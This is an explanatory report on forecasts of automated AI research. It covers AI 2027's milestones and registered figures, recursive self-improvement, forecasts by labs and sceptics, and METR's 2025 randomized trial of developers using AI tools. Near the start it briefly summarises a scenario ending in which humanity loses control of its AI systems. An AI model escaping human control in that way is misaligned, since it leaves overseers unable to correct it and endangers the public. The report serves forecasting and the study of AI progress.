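# Early forecasts of automated AI research, checked against the evidence of 2025 and 2026

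## Automating AI research: the milestones and the measures

To build a new model at an AI company, researchers think up experiments, engineers write the code, the experiments run for hours or weeks on expensive chips, and people read the results and decide what to try next. Lab automation means that AI systems take over this work. Forecasters watch it more closely than the automation of accounting or law because the work produces better AI systems, which can then take over more of it.

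In 2024 and 2025, several forecasters tried to predict how fast AI research would be automated. The best-known attempt, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story with numerical estimates. It follows OpenBrain, a company invented to avoid singling out a real one, from the middle of 2025 onward, with competitors three to nine months behind. OpenBrain's models Agent-2 and Agent-3 speed up the work on algorithms until AI does most of the company's research, which leads to Agent-4, a superhuman researcher. The story then splits into an ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing China and humanity loses control of its AI systems, and one in which the company slows down and things go better.

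Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, was a researcher at OpenAI until 2024, when he left and founded the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. Eli Lifland has a strong record in forecasting tournaments, Thomas Larsen came from AI policy work, and Romeo Dean handled the forecasts of computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable. The scenario drew attention partly because Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the years to 2026 had held up well.

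In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the team aimed for their best guess on the large questions, such as the overall timeline, and then filled in specifics that they knew were individually unlikely. He also said the numerical supplements mostly explain the team's reasoning. The team did not compute the dates first and write the story around them, partly because moving the story by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. It is therefore fairer to test the scenario's pace than any single plot event.

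### The feedback loop

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a loop usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). If a company hands a big share of its coding and experiments to its AI, the next model arrives sooner and does more of the work, so the model after that arrives sooner too.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) concentrate on the software side of the loop. A lab can apply a better algorithm almost at once, but a better chip design takes a long time to reach production. They divide software research into implementing experiments (coding, running and monitoring them) and selecting experiments (having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results). They expect AI to master implementation first, because examples of code are plentiful and a computer can often check whether a program works, whereas it is much harder to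 check whether a piece of research was worth doing.

A loop of this kind does not have to lead to runaway growth. Better AI speeds up research, but the easy ideas run out, and each further gain takes more effort than the last. The outcome depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before or more. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. An endless series of doublings would then fit into 6/(1 − 0.7) = 20 months, which is the mathematical idea behind the phrase "intelligence explosion" (real systems would hit physical limits first). If each doubling instead takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, research still speeds up, but its percentage growth rate falls.

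The forecasters' original takeoff model implied a ratio of about 0.7. Its December 2025 replacement, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), has a ratio of 1.2 in the median case once AI does all the research, assuming that only the AI's judgement about experiments keeps improving. Doublings still got faster in 38% of the simulations. More chips and better coding would speed up progress further, but the software-only loop is a contested assumption, even among people who take it seriously.

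Nobody disputes that AI is used to improve AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, notes that this is a longstanding practice in the field. On that view, the worry is humans giving up practical control over AI development, which is a narrower concern than recursion itself.

### Four milestones

The forecasters use milestones to measure progress toward full lab automation. They have changed the set of milestones over time, which makes their forecasts a little awkward to compare.

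The Superhuman Coder (SC) is the first milestone in *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* defines it as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, while being much faster and cheaper. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify that the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. A lab with 200 researchers could therefore run 6,000 agents. Elite scientists would still choose the experiments and manage large teams of agents that carry them out.

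The Automated Coder (AC) replaced SC as the main coding milestone in the later forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is a somewhat lower bar than SC, since the AI only has to beat the human coding staff working without AI and doesn't have to be thirty times as fast as the best coder. A company at this point might still keep its engineers if people and AI together did better than AI alone.

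The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) adds what the forecasters call research taste, the skill of setting directions, picking experiments and learning from them. The 2025 definition again required 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers, this time measured against the best human researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this milestone by a company's choice too, placing SAR roughly at the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers with no AI.

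In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder (SC) would already be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) or very close to one, because they thought people are bad at predicting which skills will be hard to automate. Otherwise, they thought humans alone would need about four years to get from SC to SAR with a fixed supply of chips, and that AI help would shorten this to months.

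Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work, so the company could hand over its legal, financial and strategic work as well as its research. The AI Futures Project uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a term with many meanings) to mean TED-AI when it plots its forecasts. Artificial superintelligence is a later milestone, at which AI is far better than the best humans at everything.

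### Faster coding, faster work and faster progress

People who talk about AI "speeding up research" may have any of several quantities in mind, and the numbers differ a lot.

Coding uplift is how many times faster people get coding work done with AI tools than without them; 1x means no effect. Even this is hard to measure, because people change what they work on. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities and their effect on work, asked separately about speed and value in a survey of AI use, defining value as whatever a worker, team or manager would find valuable. In an analysis of how people switch between tasks, METR (2026) explained why the answers should differ. Uplift is lowest when measured on a person's old tasks, since that misses the benefit of moving time toward work that AI has made faster. It is highest when measured on the new tasks. For example, if an engineer uses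 AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken 20 hours by hand, the speed-up is 20x, but the gain in value is smaller because she would never have spent 20 hours on that dashboard.

A researcher's productivity across the whole job differs from their coding productivity, because coding is only part of the job. The progress multiplier is a separate measure of how many times faster AI research as a whole advances with help from AI than without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by imagining a lab with AI and the same lab without it, neither of which may greatly expand its computing power. If the lab with AI achieves in one week what the other would achieve in five, the multiplier is 5. The group later renamed it "AI software R&D uplift".

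An illustration with invented numbers shows how quickly a gain shrinks on the way from code to progress. Let coding take up 40% of a researcher's job, and let AI make it twice as fast. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the whole job goes

1 / (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 1.25 times as fast.

If coding is 40% of the job and took no time, the job would still go only 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as fast. Progress also depends on the number of chips available to run experiments, which does not rise when researchers work faster. A common simplification multiplies labour by compute, each raised to a power that reflects its weight. With a weight of one half for labour and the same number of chips, 1.25x labour gives the square root of 1.25, or about 1.12x progress. Even if a coder honestly reports working four times as fast, these assumptions give a progress multiplier of only about 1.2.

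Nobody knows the right weight for labour, and much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contains a guess that labour must go about 5x as fast to double the pace of overall progress, and a reading of the AI Futures Project's model that puts the figure at around 8x. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had given an estimate that comes to roughly 40x. In the simple formula, those figures imply labour weights of about 0.43, 0.33 and 0.19. The same staff survey could therefore suggest an alarming speedup in overall progress or a fairly minor one, depending on the weight the reader assumes.

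The formula is too rigid for very large changes. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that an SC would make coding about 100 times as fast, but put the progress multiplier at only 5 because waiting for experiments and discussing their results would become the bottlenecks. If the shares of time stayed fixed, a multiplier of 5 would require coding to take up at least 80% of the job. They reached 5 by adding up several kinds of gain, including a lab's freedom to change its priorities once code takes very little time to write. Whether labs can reorganise that well is a matter of judgement, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say their figure is a best guess.

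AI-attributable acceleration compares the present with an earlier period instead of with a world without AI, and counts only the part of the change due to AI. If AI help made research go 1.2 times as fast last year and 1.8 times as fast this year, the progress multiplier is now 1.8, but the acceleration since last year is 1.5. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold based on this kind of acceleration. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when progress runs at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly accounts for the change, as opposed to more compute or other inputs.

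### Time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the pace score

A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR measures or estimates how long people need for a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to its success rate. A two-hour horizon at 50% means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, not that the model works for two hours. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tasks a computer can grade are tidier than real work. Forecasters also disagree wildly about what horizon would amount to an AC.

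The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, which makes it possible to compare models released years apart. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 160 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 80. The AI Futures Project assumes in its model that each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI.

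The scenario's authors grade it with what amounts to a pace score, which is the speed of real progress on a measure divided by the speed the scenario predicted. If the scenario predicted that a measure would rise 20 points in a year and it actually rose 15, the pace score is 0.75x.

### The most likely year and the median year

The year in the title *AI 2027* is a mode, the single most likely year. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The median is later than the mode because the event could be delayed by decades but can't happen in the past, which gives the probabilities a long tail on the late side.

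An invented forecast might give a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the other 33% spread thinly over later years or never. The mode is 2027, but the cumulative chance is only 30% by the end of that year and does not pass 50% until 2029, the median year. The forecaster can therefore call 2027 the most likely year and still be 70% confident that the milestone will not arrive by the end of it.

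In *Introducing AI 2027*, published with the scenario on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working, though Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the single most likely year. The other authors' medians were later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that he saw roughly one chance in five of events moving at least that quickly. Most of the team therefore expected events to run somewhat behind *AI 2027* when they published it.

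## What forecasters expected by the end of 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo and colleagues gave their story dates and numbers that could be checked later. Its first half runs from the middle of 2025 to September 2027. They were more confident in the chapters up to the end of 2026, which mostly extend past trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From January 2027, AI speeds up its own development in the story, and they thought the real pace that year could be around five times slower or faster than they depicted.

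### AI 2027 up to the end of 2026

In AI 2027's scenario for mid-2025, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or total up a month's expenses, but few people use them. The agents bungle enough tasks to become a running joke online, and the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. Coding agents are more useful. They take instructions over Slack, make large code changes on their own and sometimes save their users days of work. AI 2027 predicted that agents of this period would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a skilled non-expert scores about 70%.

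In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain in late 2025 finishes Agent-1, an internal model that is "good at many things but great at helping with AI research". According to the scenario, a lab could get such a model by prioritizing these skills and training on its own large codebases. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another of the scenario's supplements, estimated that training Agent-1 would take 4 × 10^27 operations, about 200 times as many as GPT-4.

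AI 2027 gives its first progress multiplier for early 2026, when OpenBrain uses Agent-1 to improve its algorithms 1.5 times as fast as normal. The scenario attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power, which still arrives at the normal rate. Overall progress would therefore run at about (1.5 + 1)/2 = 1.25 times the normal pace.

In the chapter "Coding Automation", people still do much of the work of managing Agent-1. It solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly but fails at simple tasks that take a long time, such as beating a video game it has never played. The chapter compares it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management.

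The multiplier of 1.5 was bold even compared with the team's own estimates. AI Futures Project's supplement, *Timelines Forecast*, suggested that the first agents to max out RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research engineering problems, might make researchers 50% more productive, but that waiting for chips would reduce this to perhaps 15% faster algorithmic progress. Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote the supplement, gave a range of 5% to 60% compared with 2024, when AI already helped a little. In the story, the speedup reaches 50% with a somewhat weaker model, which scores 1.3 on RE-Bench, while the supplement counts 1.5 as maxing it out.

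In the scenario, OpenBrain releases a version of Agent-1 in late 2026 that costs a tenth as much. The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil because AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches. People who can manage and check teams of AIs do very well. By January 2027, the latest Agent-1 could double the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress.

### The registered figures

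The AI 2027 story contains only some of the figures that people now use to grade it. The rest come from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which also sets out what the scenario implied for the end of 2026.

| Measure | Figure | Date in the scenario | Where the authors stated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% | Mid-2025 | Story, April 2025 |
| OSWorld | 65% | Mid-2025 | Story |
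| Valuation of the leading company | $500B | June 2025 | Review, February 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the leading company | $18B | End of 2025 | Review |
| OSWorld | 80% | Early 2026 | Story |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 85% | Early 2026 | Story |
| RE-Bench | 1.3 | Early 2026 | Story |
| Valuation of the leading company | $1T | Early 2026 | Story |
| Progress multiplier | 1.5x | Early 2026 | Story |
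| Progress multiplier | 1.9x | End of 2026 | Review |
| Annualized revenue of the leading company | $55B | 2026 | Review |
| Valuation of the leading company | $2.5T | 2026 | Review |
| 80% time horizon, 2025 timelines model | About 3 working weeks | End of 2026 | Review |
| 80% time horizon, newer model | About 1 year | End of 2026 | Review |
| Superhuman Coder (SC) | Reached | March 2027 | Story |
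| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Reached | August 2027 | Story |

The 1.9x fits the story well, since Agent-1 doubles the pace of progress a month later. The revenue figure fits slightly less well. The review gives $55B, while Dean's supplement has the leading company taking in $45B over the whole of 2026 and reaching an annualized rate of $50B by the end of the year. Dean's two numbers don't fit together well either. A company whose revenue more than triples each year ends the year at a rate far above that year's total, so $45B would imply a final rate of roughly $75B. A grader should therefore not compare a company's latest monthly rate with Dean's yearly total.

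The supplement started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success in March 2025, the value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and assumed that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. At that steady rate, it would double fewer than five times by December 2026 and reach a bit over six hours. The scenario's horizon of three working weeks, or 120 hours, requires nearly nine doublings in the same 21 months. It is that long because the scenario follows one of the faster runs of the forecasting model, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The forecasters thought this speedup was plausible because, for people, two-month tasks seem only a little harder than one-month tasks, while the step from one day to two is larger.

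The one-year figure comes from a model the team published in December 2025, with the settings adjusted by hand to match the scenario's speed. It shows what the team now thinks an AI 2027 world would look like, but the team did not record it as a forecast in April 2025. A graph the team originally shared also contained an error that made the curve too steep. The scenario can look on time or late depending on which of these curves is used, so the three-week figure seems the fairest to use.

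The benchmark forecasts from Kokotajlo's team were not unusual. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey whose participants forecast scores for the end of 2025. Their median forecasts were 88% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 55% at the time, and 1.1 on RE-Bench, up from 0.60. Kokotajlo's team expected a similar SWE-bench score half a year sooner, but its RE-Bench forecast of 1.3 for early 2026 was only slightly more ambitious than the survey's. The larger disagreements are about what happens to research once models score this well.

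### From Superhuman Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027

AI 2027 describes a scenario in which Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress in January 2027. Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering, but its research taste only matches that of a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist. Two algorithmic breakthroughs lead to Agent-3, the Superhuman Coder, in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders each working at 30 times human speed. Algorithmic progress still speeds up only fourfold, because of limited chips and diminishing returns.

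The multiplier reaches 10 in June, when losing the remaining human researchers would still halve the pace of research. It rises to 25 in August, when AI passes the SAR milestone, and to 50 in September with Agent-4.

The five months between SC and SAR follow from a short calculation. The authors guessed that people alone would need about 3.5 years, or 42 months, to close the gap. In their takeoff supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland had the multiplier at 5 for SC and 25 for SAR, and they let it grow exponentially in between. If x is the share of the gap already closed, the time needed is

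42 × ∫₀¹ dx / (5 × 5ˣ) = 42 × 0.8 / (5 × ln 5) ≈ 4.2 months.

If the multipliers are half as large, the same gap lasts more than eight months, and at a constant 1.5x it lasts 28 months. The 2027 timetable therefore depends on how much AI speeds up research, so the much smaller multipliers for 2026 are worth checking.

The other forecasters who took part in the project expected SC later. Their median forecasts, allowing for everything they could think of, were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for a panel of three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch explained that its model alone gave 2032. The panel added about a year because governments might intervene, leading labs might suffer setbacks, and the labs might not prioritize coding.

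### Forecasts from AI companies and their former staff

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in 2024. According to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), he predicted that models would outpace college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026. The scorecard's evidence includes a score of about 83% on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. This score is relevant, but a graduate's job includes much that no benchmark covers, and the prediction doesn't specify a measure for deciding whether it came true.

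Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. The first deadline fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026. He didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt judged that the 90% prediction had not come true on time, though he called the situation complicated.

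Greenblatt also thought the share of code was a poor thing to forecast. Claude probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's engineers were committing by then, yet they reported that it sped them up by only 20% to 40%.

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that its research goals included an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called such dates internal planning goals and admitted that they might be quite wrong. It is hard to tell how far they were forecasts rather than ambitions. OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it reached the first goal on time.

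Anthropic's official forecast was the boldest. In March 2025 the company sent AI policy recommendations to the White House and wrote in a public post about them, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It defined powerful AI as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The idea came from an essay by Amodei, who also wrote that such an AI could work on its own for days or weeks, and that a company could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

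The wording varied a lot, however. Greenblatt noticed that Anthropic wrote in its submission only that systems "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027, and Amodei had written in his essay that powerful AI might come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. Forecasts worded this way are hard to prove wrong. Greenblatt interpreted the forecast as a probability of about 50%.

### Greenblatt's test of the Anthropic forecast

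To make the forecast testable, Greenblatt concluded that powerful AI should be able to run AI research with essentially no human help, at least about as fast as human researchers had done it. It should also be able to do nearly all the remote scientific work of any one lab in most fields, and the large majority of white-collar jobs that people do on a computer. He proposed to call the forecast false if AI was obviously incapable of these things at the start of July 2027, a fairly generous reading of "early 2027".

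He did not want to wait that long, so he worked out what the road to powerful AI in March 2027 would probably look like. In *AI 2027*, a comparable level of ability arrives in September 2027. Greenblatt estimated that in October 2025 the world was about four months behind the story. The remaining 27 months of the story then had to fit into 17 real ones, and he shortened every step to roughly 60% of its original length. This gave him the following markers, in which the speed-ups apply to a research engineer's whole job, including meetings, and not to AI progress:

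- In March 2026, engineers work 1.8 times as fast, and AI usually succeeds at tasks that would take an engineer a day.
- In June 2026, they work almost three times as fast, and AI usually succeeds at two-week tasks.
- In September 2026, they work about five times as fast, and AI usually succeeds at tasks that would take many months.
- In December 2026, AI does all or virtually all research engineering, much faster than people could.
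- In February 2027, AI does all or virtually all AI research, and powerful AI follows a month later.

Greenblatt himself put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because METR's trend pointed to time horizons of about 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026, on tidy benchmark tasks. He also doubted that partial automation would speed up progress enough to meet the schedule, because he thought making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. For December 2026 he expected roughly what his schedule required in March, with engineers about 1.75 times as fast and AI close to handling day-long tasks.

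Greenblatt took one counterargument seriously. Eighteen months before he wrote, AI could barely do software engineering on its own, and by late 2025 it was decent at many kinds. Given this progress, someone might reasonably distrust a trend line fitted to a few years of data and expect full automation in another eighteen months. This made Greenblatt less certain, but he still thought more steps would remain after engineering, possibly taking years. Even if AI in June 2026 had matched his marker, he would have raised his probability only to about 15%.

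In December 2026 the forecast is still formally open, with about seven months left. Greenblatt's schedule called for AI to be able to do all of an AI company's research engineering by this month, and no company has publicly claimed this. A company that got there in January would be only slightly late, so missing the date by a few weeks would not settle whether the forecast fails. But the schedule allows only about three and a half months from full automation of engineering to powerful AI, which leaves little room for a later start. Greenblatt expected that if 2026 went roughly as he predicted, Anthropic would be able to tell from its own work by the end of the year that its forecast would fail.

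### What the sceptics predicted

Taylor Lunt, a programmer who thought *AI 2027* was very inaccurate, responded with *My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025). He expected that by the end of 2027 AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving". He also expected that it would not have fully automated AI research or outperformed most coders and AI researchers, and that it would not substantially speed up software projects. He predicted broad agreement that large language models were reaching a plateau, but he expected agents to stay on task for much longer and to beat a wide variety of unfamiliar video games.

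Some of Lunt's predictions are good tests. In *AI 2027*, developers make polished video games in a month by July 2027, and Lunt explicitly predicted that this would not happen. His prediction about his own productivity is a weaker test, because he predicted that he would *still believe* AI improves it by less than 25%. This is a prediction about his opinion, so no measurement could prove it wrong. The word "meaningfully" is also vague, since a lab whose progress is 1.5 times as fast because of AI may or may not count as meaningfully self-improving.

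Lunt mainly argued that language models can recall facts and follow steps but can't do the slow, partly unconscious thinking that produces a new idea. He blamed their design, in which information passes through a fixed number of layers for each word, and he believed that the model then loses its intermediate work. That belief overstates the problem. As Kokotajlo's team explained in the story, the model can use its earlier internal calculations in later steps, but results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only as written text.

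Lunt's other objection holds up better. He traced the step from SC to SAR back to its inputs and found four possibilities: a 15% chance of zero years, a 25% chance of two years, and two separate 30% chances of five years. He saw no evidence for these numbers beyond the team's intuition, and he thought the long supplements made them look more solid than they were. In December 2025 the team added a notice to its timelines supplement saying that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. The team sees this as unavoidable because there is so little evidence, whereas Lunt concluded that the team's guesses were no better than his own.

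*Comments on “AI 2027”* also disputed the business figures, calling it implausible that the leading company would take in $140B in 2027, as Dean had forecast, when OpenAI itself did not expect to pass $125B until 2029. On AI ability in general, the psychologist Gary Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the hard tasks on a list he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. *2025 in AI predictions* (Taylor, 2025) marked this prediction as correct.

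### Which forecasts have come due

Graders can already score all the forecasts for 2025, the early-2026 benchmark figures, Amodei's two deadlines and OpenAI's deadline for a research intern. Taylor found that most of the predictions she checked for 2025 had overestimated AI. She added that this partly reflects who makes such predictions, since people who expect little to happen in a year seldom announce it. Two other forecasts in her collection have since come due. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, expected models to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and the researcher known as Davidad guessed that AI would probably have closed the loop of improving its own algorithms by December 2026.

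The scenario's figures for the end of 2026 are due now. Revenue and valuation are fairly easy to check when companies or their investors disclose them. The 1.9x multiplier is much harder to check, because nobody can run the same lab without AI for comparison. Even METR's time horizons become hard to measure when tasks take people weeks.

The superhuman coder (SC) forecast for March 2027, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) forecast for August 2027 and OpenAI's forecast of an automated researcher have not yet come due. Lunt's forecast runs to the end of 2027. AI Futures Project warned in its review that people would probably not be able to tell with much confidence from the indicators at the end of 2026 whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. In the AI 2027 scenario, the AI R&D progress multiplier rises only from 1.5 to about 2 during 2026, then reaches 50 in the following nine months. A lab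 that was exactly on that schedule today would therefore be hard to distinguish from one where AI was useful but the takeoff was still years away.

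## Randomized trials of developers working with AI tools

A randomized trial is the most direct way to measure coding uplift. A developer may seem faster with AI because the AI helps, or because she uses it mostly on easy tasks. If researchers randomly choose the tasks on which she may use AI, the tasks with and without it should be about equally hard on average, and any large difference in working time probably comes from the AI.

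Early trials found that AI tools made developers more productive. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that developers with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type, were 55.8% more productive at building a simple web server. In three later field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that most of that gain went to junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

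### How METR ran its 2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) tried to avoid two weaknesses of earlier trials. Some had used artificial exercises, which resemble the material that AI models learn from. Others had used real work but measured output with counts such as lines of code, which can rise just because AI writes wordier code or people split their work into smaller pieces.

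Sixteen experienced open-source developers took part, who on average had worked on their project for five years. The projects were large and old, averaging over a million lines of code, and had strict standards for new contributions. Each developer listed real bugs, features and other tasks that needed doing, split any that would take more than about two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.

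A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI wasn't allowed, they could still use a search engine but no generative AI. The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, mostly in February and March 2025.

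The developers reported their own working time, including time spent on changes reviewers asked for. Since people can misremember how long they worked, Becker and colleagues also had the developers record their screens. On the tasks with usable recordings, AI added 25% to the recorded time and 24% to the reported time, so errors in self-reporting don't explain the result.

To estimate the effect, the researchers fitted this equation:

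log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI tools and 0 if not, and F is the developer's earlier forecast of the time without AI. Including F corrects for chance differences in difficulty between the tasks assigned to each condition. Because the equation uses logarithms, the effect is a percentage change in time, equal to e^β − 1, and a short task counts as much as a long one.

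Tasks in the AI group took 19% longer after correction for difficulty, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Comparing average times without that correction gives an increase of 34%, partly because slightly harder tasks were assigned to the AI group by chance.

### Expected, felt and measured speed

The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and 88 outside experts in economics and machine learning had forecast even larger savings. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20%. The table also gives each figure as a coding uplift, which is 1 divided by the relative time (1/1.19 = 0.84, for example).

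| Estimate | Change in working time | Coding uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 1.64x |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured | 19% more (2% to 39% more) | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |

The developers could tell fairly well which tasks would take long, and AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest time savings. But they were wrong about AI's average effect, even after dozens of hours of using it.

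The developers felt that AI tools made them 1.25 times as fast, but their measured speed was 0.84 times their speed without the tools. This gap is a good reason to be careful with surveys in which lab staff estimate their own speed. The felt figure was about 1.5 times the measured one, but dividing every self-report by 1.5 would be a mistake, because the ratio comes from 16 people using tools from early 2025 and nobody knows whether it holds for other people or later tools.

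### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found some support for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. They warned against relying on any single explanation, because splitting 246 tasks into subgroups leaves too few in each for firm conclusions.

One of the five is overconfidence. The developers were free to ignore the AI, so anyone who noticed it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. Another is how well they knew their projects. AI slowed them down more on familiar kinds of task than on unfamiliar ones, where it could save a lot of searching. A developer working with an unfamiliar feature of the version-control system Git thought AI had saved him three hours.

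The size and complexity of the projects probably mattered too, as did knowledge that the developers had never written down. For example, a maintainer may know that an odd line has to stay because old data depends on it, but the model has no access to that information.

The fifth explanation is that the AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code. In the recordings of work where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. They did less coding and searching, but this didn't make up for the lost time.

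The evidence was against several simpler explanations for the slowdown. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with it, so an unfamiliar editor was probably not the cause. Developers also mostly followed the rule against using AI on some tasks, with recordings showing only three violations in 54 such tasks. The models were not out of date either, since most developers used some of the best available at the time.

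It remains unclear whether the developers accepted slower work because AI made it more comfortable. Some found work with AI less tiring, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Developers may also have done more within each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast time, but this difference could easily be due to chance, and those who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others.

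The slowdown seems hard to reconcile with benchmarks, since METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon at about an hour and many of the trial's tasks were about that long. To investigate, METR had the model attempt 18 of the trial's tasks alone, and reported the results in *Research Update* (2025). The model's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, not far from what the time horizon would suggest. But METR staff reviewed 15 of the attempts and found none that a maintainer could have accepted without changes. Even the code that passed usually lacked adequate tests or documentation.

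This explains why an AI tool can score well on a benchmark without saving anyone much time, but it doesn't fully explain a slowdown. METR guessed that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair an attempt, compared with 1.3 hours for the maintainers to do the original task. Those figures suggest that the tools would save time, unless prompting, waiting and failed attempts used up the difference. The figures are also rough guesses by people who don't maintain the projects.

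### Objections to the trial

Sixteen developers is a small sample, and the interval comes close to zero. It would be somewhat wider if the calculation also allowed for chance in which developers took part, so it is uncertain whether AI slowed these developers by anything like 19%. It is much clearer that they did not get the speedup they expected, because they had forecast a 24% saving and even the favourable end of the interval is 2% more time.

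METR also paid the developers $150 an hour, which gave them no reason to hurry. Becker and colleagues chose hourly pay because a bonus per task would have encouraged developers to split up their work or lower their standards. The rate was the same with and without AI, so slow work alone would not produce a difference between the two conditions.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) suspected that the developers hadn't had enough practice. Over half had never used Cursor before, and AI did speed up the one developer listed as having more than 50 hours of experience with it. That evidence weakened after publication, when a second developer told METR that he had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks cut the average speedup among the most practised users from about 25% to roughly zero.

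Nate Rush, who co-wrote the trial, replied to Willison in an online discussion that some earlier trials had found gains among developers with no more experience of their tools than METR's had, so inexperience can't easily explain why METR's result was different. Over 90% of METR's developers had already used language models, and the forecasters had known how experienced they were. Rush added that heavy AI users may get worse at working without it, which would make AI look more helpful in a trial even if they worked no faster with AI than before. He accepted that some skills might develop only after hundreds of hours of use, and the trial could not rule this out.

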